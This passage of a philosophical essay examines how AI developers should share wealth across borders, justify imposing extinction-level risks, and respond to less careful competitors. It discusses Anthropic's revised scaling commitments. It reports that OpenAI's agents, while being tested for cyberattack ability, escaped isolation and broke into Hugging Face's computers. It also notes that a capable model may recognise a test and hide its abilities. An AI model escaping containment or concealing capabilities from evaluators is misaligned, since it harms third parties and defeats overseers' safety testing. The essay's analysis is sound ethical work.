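None of the main schemes for sharing AI wealth through a government meets the standard of universal benefit. OpenAI's mission refers to "all of humanity", but Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* says its chief executive's plan is for six companies to give the United States government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion. Sanders would also pay his dividend to Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. The idea has support on both sides of American politics. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to Vice President Vance, President Trump favours giving the American people a stake in AI companies.

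Sanders's partial answer is that the American people need the power to make sure that AI benefits humanity, according to remarks quoted in PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*. On this account, Americans would be trustees for everyone else. But trustees don't normally pay the proceeds to themselves. And the fund's managers would not have to vote its shares in everyone's interest. According to Newsday, the bill's summary describes them as blocking decisions "that hurt the American people".

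A better defence is that a parliament answers to its own voters, and other countries are free to look after theirs. Mint's *Safety net cue*, an Indian opinion piece, takes the American share giveaways as a sign that India may need to redesign its welfare system. But India can't take half the stock of an American company. If every country shares only the AI wealth within its reach, most people will live in countries with very little to share.

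To see how much the choice of recipients matters, suppose a fund with no running costs pays out $350 billion in one year, the amount Sanders's fund would distribute. The United States has about 340 million people, and the world has about 8.2 billion. Typical income per person, counting children, is roughly $30,000 a year in the United States, $3,000 in the world as a whole, and $730, or $2 a day, among the world's poorest tenth. The two lower figures are adjusted for local prices.

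| Who gets an equal share | Number of people | Payment each | Typical yearly income | Payment as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US residents | 340 million | $1,030 | $30,000 | 3.4% |
| Everyone in the world | 8.2 billion | $43 | $3,000 | 1.4% |
| The poorest tenth of the world | 820 million | $427 | $730 | 58% |

Americans would receive the largest payment in dollars, but the payment would be largest relative to income for the poorest tenth. The last row probably understates the effect, because a dollar often buys two or three times as much in a very poor country as in the United States. At those prices, the payment would more than double a typical recipient's income.

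If each doubling of income is worth the same to anyone, and everyone in a group has that group's typical income, equal shares for the whole world would do about ten times as much good as equal shares for Americans. Paying only the poorest tenth would do about 33 times as much, even without the extra weight that Parfit's view gives to the worst off.

A company that says it wants to benefit humanity but pays Americans first needs a reason strong enough to outweigh a difference this large. The difference doesn't prove that the money should go to the poorest tenth, because any American with a claim to compensation would still have it, and people just above the cut-off would get nothing.

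### Whether a company has compatriots

Charles Beitz gave the classic argument against sharing benefits only within one country in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). Rawls's difference principle applies to people who take part in a common system of cooperation. Beitz argued that trade and investment had made the world such a system, so the principle should cover everyone. Nobody deserves to be born in a rich country, any more than to be born into a rich family. AI fits his description well, since developers rely on chips from Taiwan, writing from around the world and customers in most of it.

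Thomas Pogge relied on a less controversial premise, that people must not harm others. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he argued that rich countries uphold international rules that predictably keep people poor. For example, whoever seizes power in a country may sell its oil and borrow in its name. He proposed a levy on the use of natural resources that would raise about 1% of world output for the poorest people. He saw these payments as closer to compensation than to aid. His argument applies to a developer only if it helps to uphold such rules, for instance by lobbying for tax rules that let it earn money in poor countries without paying tax there.

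Rawls himself rejected a global difference principle. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined two countries that start with the same wealth and population. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers an easier life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first to pay the second. He accepted a duty to help societies that are too poor or badly governed to sustain decent institutions, but he thought the duty ends once they can. His example is less persuasive for AI, because Malawi's lack of a frontier developer isn't the result of a choice to work less.

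Thomas Nagel gave a different reason in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). A state forces its citizens to obey laws that it makes in their name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. No world government makes laws in everyone's name, so there is no equivalent duty between strangers in different countries. Nagel still thought everyone has a humanitarian duty to relieve extreme need, wherever it occurs.

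The four philosophers would therefore disagree less about the poorest tenth than about people in the middle. If a translator in Ohio and one in Portugal lost the same job to the same AI system, and neither was destitute, Beitz would treat them alike, whereas Nagel would let the American government help only the American.

Nagel's reasoning is much harder for a company to use. OpenAI, for example, doesn't make laws in the name of Americans, and having a home country for tax purposes doesn't give it compatriots in the sense that matters to Nagel. Its founders and staff do have compatriots, and are free to favour them with their own money. Investors may come from anywhere. For example, the Abu Dhabi firm MGX took part in one of Anthropic's recent funding rounds, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

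Reciprocity is the best argument for favouring Americans, but it doesn't entitle them to priority in whatever a company shares voluntarily. American developers depend on American courts and publicly funded research, and some ask for the state's protection. Anthropic, for example, supports tighter export controls on advanced chips to preserve the lead of "America and our democratic allies". A company that asks for such help owes the country something in return, but it can meet that obligation by paying its taxes and cooperating on security.

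The philosopher Robert Goodin offered a way to reconcile special duties with concern for everyone. He argued in 1988 that states look after their own citizens, much as each lifeguard watches one stretch of beach, because dividing the work protects more people. When a stretch has no lifeguard, the others have to help. On this view, a developer's voluntary money should go first where no government can step in. The translator in Ohio has a government that can tax the developer. The translator in Portugal has a welfare state, but one with little access to the developer's profits. A farm worker in Malawi has neither a welfare state nor a government that can tax the developer.

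### Money, access and the means to build AI

Sharing AI's benefits across borders raises practical problems that a national dividend avoids, but there are reasons to do it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sets out three motives. The first is to speed up growth in poorer countries and help workers whose jobs AI replaces. The second is technological self-determination, which means that poorer countries can develop and regulate AI themselves instead of depending on foreign companies. The third is geopolitical, since leading AI states can offer benefits in exchange for cooperation on safety or support against a rival.

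Each motive favours different recipients. A programme to reduce poverty would start with the nearly 700 million people who, according to Dennis and colleagues, live in extreme poverty. A programme for self-determination would mainly reach engineers and companies in countries that already have them. A geopolitical programme would favour governments whose cooperation is valuable, and the poorest countries may have little to offer. Anyone judging a promise to share "with the world" should therefore ask what the giver hopes to gain.

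The first option is to share the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data, training methods and skilled people. These can support local industries and systems designed for local languages. But they are hard to share separately, because chips are of little use without engineers, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. The main danger is that recipients could build harmful systems, or join the race to build the most powerful ones and take less care over safety.

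Sharing access to finished systems spares recipients the cost of building them. In early 2025, a paid ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which is at least 20% of average income in the poorest countries. Lower prices there would help, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get them. Access is worth little without an internet connection, and in 2023 only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online. Sharing access can also help criminals and hostile governments, and a country that relies on a foreign system is vulnerable to threats to cut off its access.

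Financial proceeds are more flexible, since recipients can spend the money on AI or on something they need more. The difficulties are mostly legal and political. Directors may owe the profits to their shareholders, and rich countries have a poor record of sending money abroad. Only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations, exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. A corrupt government may divert the payments, but a foreign company that bypasses the government makes choices that should belong to the receiving country's citizens.

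Dennis and colleagues don't settle whether to divide the proceeds by country, by population or by need. Equal shares per country would be absurdly unequal per person, though they may sound fair in a negotiation between governments. If the 193 members of the United Nations split $350 billion equally, each would get about $1.8 billion. That is about $180,000 for each person in Tuvalu, which has roughly 10,000 inhabitants, and about $1.25 for each person in India.

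They also warn that sharing may be unnecessary if AI spreads through the market anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's free models. But free models don't replace a lost wage, so this objection applies more to subsidising access than to sharing money.

Sharing capability differs from sharing money because it changes what recipients can do to other people. A poor family with an extra $427 can buy food or a roof, but a government with a powerful AI system can also use it to watch its citizens more closely or attack another country's computers. The people at risk may not have received anything or agreed to the transfer, so the recipient's consent is not enough to justify it.

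Capability also gives recipients independence, which is hard to separate from the danger of misuse. A developer can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers, which protects the public if someone misuses it but leaves honest users dependent on the developer. If people can download the model instead, nobody can cut them off or recall the model if it proves dangerous. For the same reason, sharing technology with a country that lags behind could make it think the race is worth joining. A credible promise of money could discourage it from joining, because it would have less to lose by staying behind.

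Narrow tools avoid some of this conflict. Anthropic is working with the Gates Foundation to improve its Claude models for farming and to release datasets on local crops as public goods. Nearly two billion people depend on small farms for their income, and a crop dataset is hard to turn into a weapon. For more powerful systems, sharing money is usually safer than sharing the technology. But money gives recipients no control over the technology, so a developer that shares only money still has to answer to them for the risks it takes.

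## Judging whether a developer may impose a risk on others

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could conduct cyberattacks. It had meant to keep them isolated, but they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test or to bear the risk that it would go wrong. The test was therefore a risk imposition, meaning that it exposed others to a chance of harm they had not chosen. OpenAI would have imposed the same risk if the agents had never escaped, but Hugging Face would probably not have known about it.

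A rule against imposing any risk without consent would have protected Hugging Face, but hardly anyone could follow it. Driving through a town slightly raises the chance that each resident will be run over. If every resident had a veto, nobody could drive there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk calls the result "a society of stalemates". At the other extreme, a rule allowing any risk whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms would let a company endanger one group of people for the convenience of another, provided the second group was large enough. Most philosophers who write about risk are looking for a rule between these two.

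### Expected value

The expected value of a decision is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The calculation uses what people could know when they decided. If a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy lorry, the owner's decision not to reinforce it is wrong even if the lorry gets across. For the same reason, a developer can't defend a dangerous release by pointing out that nothing terrible happened.

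Critics object that expected value rules out some reasonable kinds of caution. Many people would rather accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies than a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die together, because they especially want to avoid large disasters. This preference conflicts with expected value, since the second risk has half the expected deaths. Minimizing expected deaths also means choosing a 90% chance of killing one particular person over a 1% chance of death for each of a hundred people (0.9 expected deaths rather than one), which seems very unfair to the one person.

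Regulators sometimes put a monetary value on preventing deaths. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes decisions, uses about £1 million per death, and more for risks that people particularly dread. At £1 million per death, a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people on Earth, or 82 million expected deaths, would cost £82 trillion, close to a year of world output. A developer that expects AI to transform the world economy could claim benefits on that scale, so this test alone doesn't rule out imposing the risk.

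### Rights, compensation and fair exchange

A right not to be killed is supposed to protect people from such calculations. Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating a right would itself violate it. If any chance does, nobody may drive, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. If only chances above some threshold do, someone has to justify the threshold. Nozick thought that would be hard for people who believe that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, because they set no minimum for the size of a harm and it would be odd to set one for its probability.

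Nozick's solution was partly to let people take some risks with others if they pay for any harm they cause. He didn't think payment was always enough, because people would fear serious injuries even if they knew they would be compensated, and he thought a society could ban acts that cause such fear. Compensation suits the Hugging Face breach fairly well, because the company can add up what it spent investigating and repairing its systems and ask OpenAI for the money, but after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate.

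The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but he accepts that other considerations often override it. On his view, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but each of them gains from being able to drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. Someone who lives under the flight path of a rescue helicopter bears a small risk that it will crash into her house, but it may one day take her to hospital.

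Under Hansson's rule, a developer may impose a risk on people only if they share in the benefits. It can't justify endangering someone by pointing to gains for its customers or for the world on average. Hugging Face might have had reason to accept some danger from cybersecurity tests if every developer had to isolate its agents properly, warn possible victims quickly, and share what it learned about defending against attacks. The rule gives less guidance on how large a risk may be. People will also disagree about whether a system of risk-taking works to someone's advantage, because that depends on how she would have fared without it.

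### Prospects and outcomes

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is the view that an act is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject a principle permitting it. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time, so a million mild headaches never outweigh one death. Risk makes the view harder to apply, because a person's objection could depend on her prospects before the act or on what actually happens to her.

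Suppose a disease will leave each of a million children with a slight limp. A vaccine would prevent this but would kill about ten of them, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Judged beforehand (*ex ante*), each child trades a certain limp for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and many parents would accept that. Judged afterwards (*ex post*), about ten children have died so that the others could walk normally, and their objection to the vaccine is stronger than any other child's objection to a limp.

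Johann Frick (2015) defends judging by prospects in *Contractualism and social risk*, explaining how contractualists can take account of numbers without adding up different people's claims. Rüger replies in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that this approach has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge by outcomes. Suikkanen finds problems with both views in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. If only prospects matter, the verdict depends heavily on whether anyone knows who the victims will be, even when the same number of people will die. Contractualists who look only at outcomes, however, seem to forbid risks that almost everyone accepts. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

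This dispute affects what victims can claim. If Hugging Face's prospects before the test were good enough, a contractualist who looks only at prospects has no obvious reason to think that OpenAI owes Hugging Face anything for the damage. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* counts a similar result against the view, because victims of risky but useful practices ought to receive reasonable compensation. That seems right, and a company with good reason to run a dangerous test should still pay when the test damages someone else's property.

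### Häggström's case against the AI companies

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) applies the ethics of risk to AI developers. He begins with an example in which you are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives. A drawbridge starts to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

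Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He grants that a useful product for millions of people is worth far more than five minutes. But the driver put four lives at stake, while the release put eight billion at stake, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the danger. The driver also asked his passengers for permission, while Altman had asked almost nobody. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger obligation to hold back than the driver did. The comparison doesn't show how large a benefit would justify the risk, though. A passenger having a heart attack might well tell the driver to jump if the hospital were across the bridge.

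Häggström doesn't demand zero risk. A 1 in 10³⁰ chance that GPT-5 would end civilisation would hardly concern him. At one in a million, the expected toll is about 8,000 deaths, which he takes very seriously but doesn't treat as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI would save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't state his, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double digits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated the risk at 10% to 25% in 2023. These numbers are all personal judgements that nobody can check.

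Even a limit that everyone accepted could fail if developers applied it to each release separately. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's models. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. At 1% each, it would take 69. The risks may not be independent, since one safe release is some evidence that a similar one will be safe, but a sensible limit would still cover the total risk from all releases.

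Since nobody can measure the risk, it matters a lot who has to prove what. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model, and he thinks their current tests can't show this. A finite number of tests can't cover every situation that a model will meet in use, and a clever enough model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers also have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test, is an example of this last problem.

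Häggström sees the first nuclear explosion, in 1945, as a precedent for the release of GPT-4. The physicists thought it very unlikely that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but a report on the question called for more work on it, and the people in charge went ahead with the test. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 likewise found that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, but called for further research, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

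Putting the burden of proof on developers is reasonable, because they create the risk and know the most about it. But no existing method could show that a model's chance of causing extinction is below, say, one in a million, so in practice Häggström's demand would stop the most advanced work until someone finds one. He accepts this, since he considers it impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees of safety. He also thinks the companies' usual excuse, that a competitor would do it anyway, explains their behaviour but doesn't justify it.

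Consent would be another way to justify the risk. Häggström doesn't ask for everyone's consent, because giving everyone a veto would stop nearly every large project. Hansson argues that anything less than unanimity should not count as informed consent, since individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, which *Full speed ahead!* (2026) specifies as that of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority might give a developer the authority to go ahead, depending on who has the right to decide, but it could still leave billions of people facing a risk they had voted against.

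Nobody yet knows what such a vote would show. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) mentions that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement calling for international action against uncontrolled superintelligence. That is fewer than two in every 100,000 people worldwide.

### Limits in numbers

Safety regulators have had to decide how much risk a company may impose on its neighbours. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, broadly acceptable, and, in between, tolerable only if the company makes them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to the consultancy Risktec, the highest tolerable risk of death per year is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers, while a risk to the public of 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable.

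HSE explains that one justification for a ceiling on risk is that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. A risk above the ceiling is then unacceptable "whatever the benefits". Nozick found this kind of threshold hard to justify in theory, but regulators use one because they have to decide which factories may operate.

A 1% chance of extinction within a year is 100 times the ceiling for the public and 10,000 times the broadly acceptable level. If the same 1% were spread evenly over ten years, the annual risk would still be about ten times the ceiling. Aaronson's 2% would have to be spread over two centuries to meet the ceiling.

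Even the ceiling is probably too high for a risk of extinction. A factory that exposes 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 can expect to kill one of them every ten years. A developer that exposed everyone on Earth to the same risk could expect to kill 820,000 people a year, and the disaster would leave no survivors. HSE wrote in a paper on nuclear power that the same limits needn't apply to every industry, because people tolerate some risks more readily than others. The size and permanence of the harm support a lower limit more strongly than this point would support a higher one if a developer cited it.

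In practice, a developer also could not show that it had met any numerical limit on extinction risk. Engineers can use records of past failures to estimate how often a pressure vessel will burst, but nobody has such records for extinction.

### The cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks humanity is more like the passenger with the heart attack. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that he thinks superintelligence could cure. He thinks it could also cure ageing.

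His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If people would have only 60 years left after a successful launch, it is true only for risks below one-third.

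Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best time to wait in his basic model is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the starting risk of extinction, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are people's yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best wait is about three years, by which time the risk is about 10%. If the starting risk is 1%, it is best to launch immediately unless research removes more than about 90% of the remaining risk each year.

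These answers depend heavily on *m*₀, which Bostrom sets at 2.5% a year because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 0.76% of the world's population a year. The rate is this low because most people alive today are young enough that they probably won't die soon, so the model makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. With the actual death rate, the best wait in the 20% example is about eight years, and the risk at launch is about 3%. Bostrom is still right that people die because of delay, but the wait his basic model gives is too short.

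Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for people who care less about the distant future or who value each extra year less as their lives get longer. They also assume that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of these models, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by pushing the work into secret military programmes. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

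The surgery comparison leaves out consent, as Häggström points out. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, but whoever launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who have refused it. Häggström also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but a life-expectancy calculation can't refute it, because people may care about things other than living as long as possible.

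Bostrom writes that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, though it may be part of a more plausible view.

### One gamble under every test

Suppose a developer could launch a system today that has a 1% chance of killing everyone immediately and otherwise lets everyone live 20 years longer. The average person, with 40 years left, would lose 0.4 years in expectation (1% of 40) and gain 19.8 (99% of 20), for a net gain of 19.4 years. Even a five-month extension would be enough to make up for the 1% risk.

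Now suppose that only the richer half of the world would get the extra years. The other half would face the same 1% risk and get nothing for it.

| Test | May the developer launch if everyone gains? | May it launch if only the richer half gains? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Yes | Yes, because the average gain is still 9.5 years |
| Rights with compensation | Only if the longer life counts as compensation in advance | Not without some other compensation for the poorer half |
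| Hansson's fair system | Yes, if the system is fair in other ways | No |
| Contractualism, judged by prospects | Yes | Yes, because a claim to 19.4 years is stronger than a claim to 0.4 |
| Contractualism, judged by outcomes | No, if unlikely deaths count in full | The same |
| Majority consent | Only if most people agree | The same, and the poorer half would have little reason to agree |
| The British ceiling for the public | No | No |

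Hansson and contractualists who judge by prospects disagree about the second case. The contractualists compare the strongest claims on each side, so the claim of someone who bears the risk and gains nothing can still be outweighed, because her expected loss is small. Hansson would say the developer has no right to use her in this way. His rule fits better with the idea that a developer owes something to each person it endangers.

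Judging by outcomes works differently for this gamble than for the vaccine. When a million children get the vaccine, some of them are almost certain to die. With this gamble, either everyone dies or, far more likely, nobody does. If unlikely deaths count in full, the developer is not allowed to launch, because losing 40 years is worse than missing out on 20. But the same reasoning would forbid airlines from flying. If an objection counts for less when the harm is unlikely, the developer may launch, just as it may when we judge by prospects.

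With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, even a contractualist who counts unlikely deaths in full might allow the launch, since people would miss out on far more years without it than they could lose from it. But Bostrom's calculation treats a death from AI and a death from old age as equally bad. She could still refuse if she thinks that killing people is worse than failing to save them from old age. Most people do think so, and safety regulation reflects this view. HSE limits the danger that a company adds to people's lives, and doesn't allow more on the grounds that they will die eventually anyway.

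### Age, poverty and future people

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Suppose waiting a year would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying during that year, so she should want to wait. A frail 85-year-old might have a 10% chance of dying before the launch, so an immediate launch would be better for him. He might still prefer to wait for his grandchildren's sake.

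Poverty has a similar effect to old age in Bostrom's models, because people whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain. In the example with 20 extra years, someone should accept a risk of up to 33% if their life would get no better in other ways, and up to 78% if it would become three times as good. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off is therefore a reason to launch earlier.

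That argument works only if poor people get the benefits. If medicine that stops ageing reached Malawi 20 years after it reached California, many Malawians would share the risk of extinction but die before they gained anything. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of which countries would benefit most. A developer that wants to use his argument would have to guarantee access for the people it claims to help.

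Some people also think that a person who has lived to about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view, the young have much more to lose from an early launch than the old have to gain, so waiting longer is better. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

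These calculations count only people alive today. For them, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide from all causes in 16 months. Removing that risk would therefore be worth a delay of up to 16 months, if the system would otherwise prevent all deaths as soon as it was launched.

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. Häggström reports an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If their lives count equally, reducing the risk by one in a million would be worth 10 billion lives, or about 160 years of delay. Removing a 1% risk would be worth more than 1.5 million years of delay. Häggström is wary of such numbers and considers them unnecessary, since the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

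Someone who distrusts these estimates can still count the next generation. If that generation is about as large as the present population, including it doubles the expected loss from a 1% risk and raises the acceptable delay to about two years and eight months. Contractualists have more trouble counting future people, because someone who never exists can't object to anything. HSE requires stricter measures when a harm is uncertain and could be irreversible or affect future generations, so it doesn't have to estimate how many future people there will be.

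## Deciding what is owed when competitors do not hold back

The argument that a competitor would go ahead anyway, which Häggström rejects, is sometimes sound if the competitor would be less careful. A sober driver may reasonably take the wheel on an icy road that she thinks nobody should use, if her drunk friend would otherwise drive the same passengers. Whether a developer is in her position depends partly on facts about its competitors and partly on whether it matters morally that others would do the same.

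### What would happen if a developer stopped

The factual part of the argument is a prediction that a rival would build a comparable system about as soon and with less care. If the rival needed another year, the developer could give safety researchers that year by stopping, even though someone would eventually build the system.

The sober driver can also rely on there being only one car, so her friend can't drive while she does. AI developers each build their own systems, and if the careful one continues, the careless one usually does too. Suppose the careful developer's system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the careless rival's has a 3% chance, and the two risks are independent. If both continue, the total risk is about 4.9%. If the careful developer stops, it falls to 3%. Continuing therefore makes the world safer only if the careful developer's presence cuts the rival's risk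 from 3% to below about 1%.

Anthropic thinks it does make its rivals more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. In a later essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi replies that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence also encourages others to race towards it, and that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei's evidence shows that rivals copy some practices that help them recruit, but not that they have become anything like two-thirds less dangerous.

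The prediction is more plausible for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so a second model with equally weak safeguards adds little danger. But each developer's tests add a separate risk that agents will escape. Other developers might also have been careless when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but that did not reduce the harm to Hugging Face.

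### Doing what someone else would have done

The moral part of the argument is that a developer may do something harmful if someone else would otherwise do it. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because another scientist would take it if he refused. Glover accepted that people who judge acts by their results can't dismiss the excuse without looking at side effects, such as whether refusing would influence other people.

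Glover was less sympathetic to the idea that a contribution can be too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice the difference any single bandit makes, but the whole village goes hungry. A developer makes the bandits' mistake if it ignores the danger from its model because other developers' models pose a much larger danger in total.

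Two developers can also each excuse releasing a dangerous system by saying that the other will release one anyway. Both may be right, and if the excuse is valid, neither would be to blame for a resulting catastrophe. Derek Parfit avoided this result by arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. His argument works well for developers who could stop together, but it is weaker against a developer whose rival would continue regardless of what others did.

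In that case the developer can still use the sober driver's defence. If people face a lower risk because the developer continues, they have little reason to want it to stop. But the developer profits from reaching that conclusion, so it should have to show that the comparison is right and not just plausible.

### Fair shares when others default

Some duties depend on what other people do. Suppose five developers each owe $2 billion to a $10 billion fund for displaced workers, and three of them pay nothing. Peter Singer's argument about the drowning child suggests that the other two should make up the difference if they can. Liam Murphy disagrees in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He sees beneficence as a shared project in which nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part, so the two developers still owe only $2 billion each.

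David Miller similarly concludes in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011) that people who have done their fair share have done what justice requires, although they may have other good reasons to do more. Anja Karnein objects in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) that people in need should not have to suffer because some of those who owe them help are behaving unfairly.

Under Murphy's view, a duty to give could even shrink. If a developer pays its $2 billion while its rivals pay nothing, the rivals can undercut its prices. If it loses $500 million in profits as a result, it would owe only $1.5 billion, keeping its total sacrifice at $2 billion.

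Murphy's limit is about beneficence, and it would be strange to apply it to a duty not to endanger people. If half the haulage firms in a town stop checking their lorries' brakes, the others still have to check theirs. A firm that does so isn't doing its rivals' share, because it is only controlling a danger that it creates itself. If its rivals' prices are now so low that it can't afford the checks, it should stop running lorries. A developer might owe a fair share of the cost of defending the public against other companies' models, but its duty not to cause a catastrophe itself isn't limited to a fair share.

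Other people's conduct can still change what being careful involves. On a motorway where everyone else is speeding, driving very slowly may be dangerous. Likewise, a developer might be right to give security teams a powerful tool it would otherwise hold back, because attackers already have a similar one. But others' carelessness can also make the duty stricter. If factories upstream have polluted a river almost to the point where it poisons people, the next factory has to discharge less than it could into a clean river. Under a limit on the total risk from AI, one developer's recklessness would similarly leave less room for everyone else.

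### The wording of the promises

A conditional commitment is a promise that lapses or weakens if something happens, such as a rival pressing ahead. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, read more like an unconditional promise. As quoted by PC Gamer, it required a pause in training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Anthropic could always revise the policy, and in later versions it warned that it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them.

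Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that pledge with promises that depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for, so it weakened the promise on the basis of a forecast.

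GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason, which I find more persuasive. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare it, which could mislead the public about the risk. But an outside body could decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, so the incentive alone is not a reason to drop the pause.

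An Anthropic executive defended the change, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Critics replied that if the promise had depended on competitors all along, the company should have said so. They have a point, since employees and policymakers may have relied on the promise as unconditional.

The new promises apply mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment to delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained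 the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could feasibly adopt too, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

None of this requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover, but Anthropic could keep that commitment and still decide not to pause.

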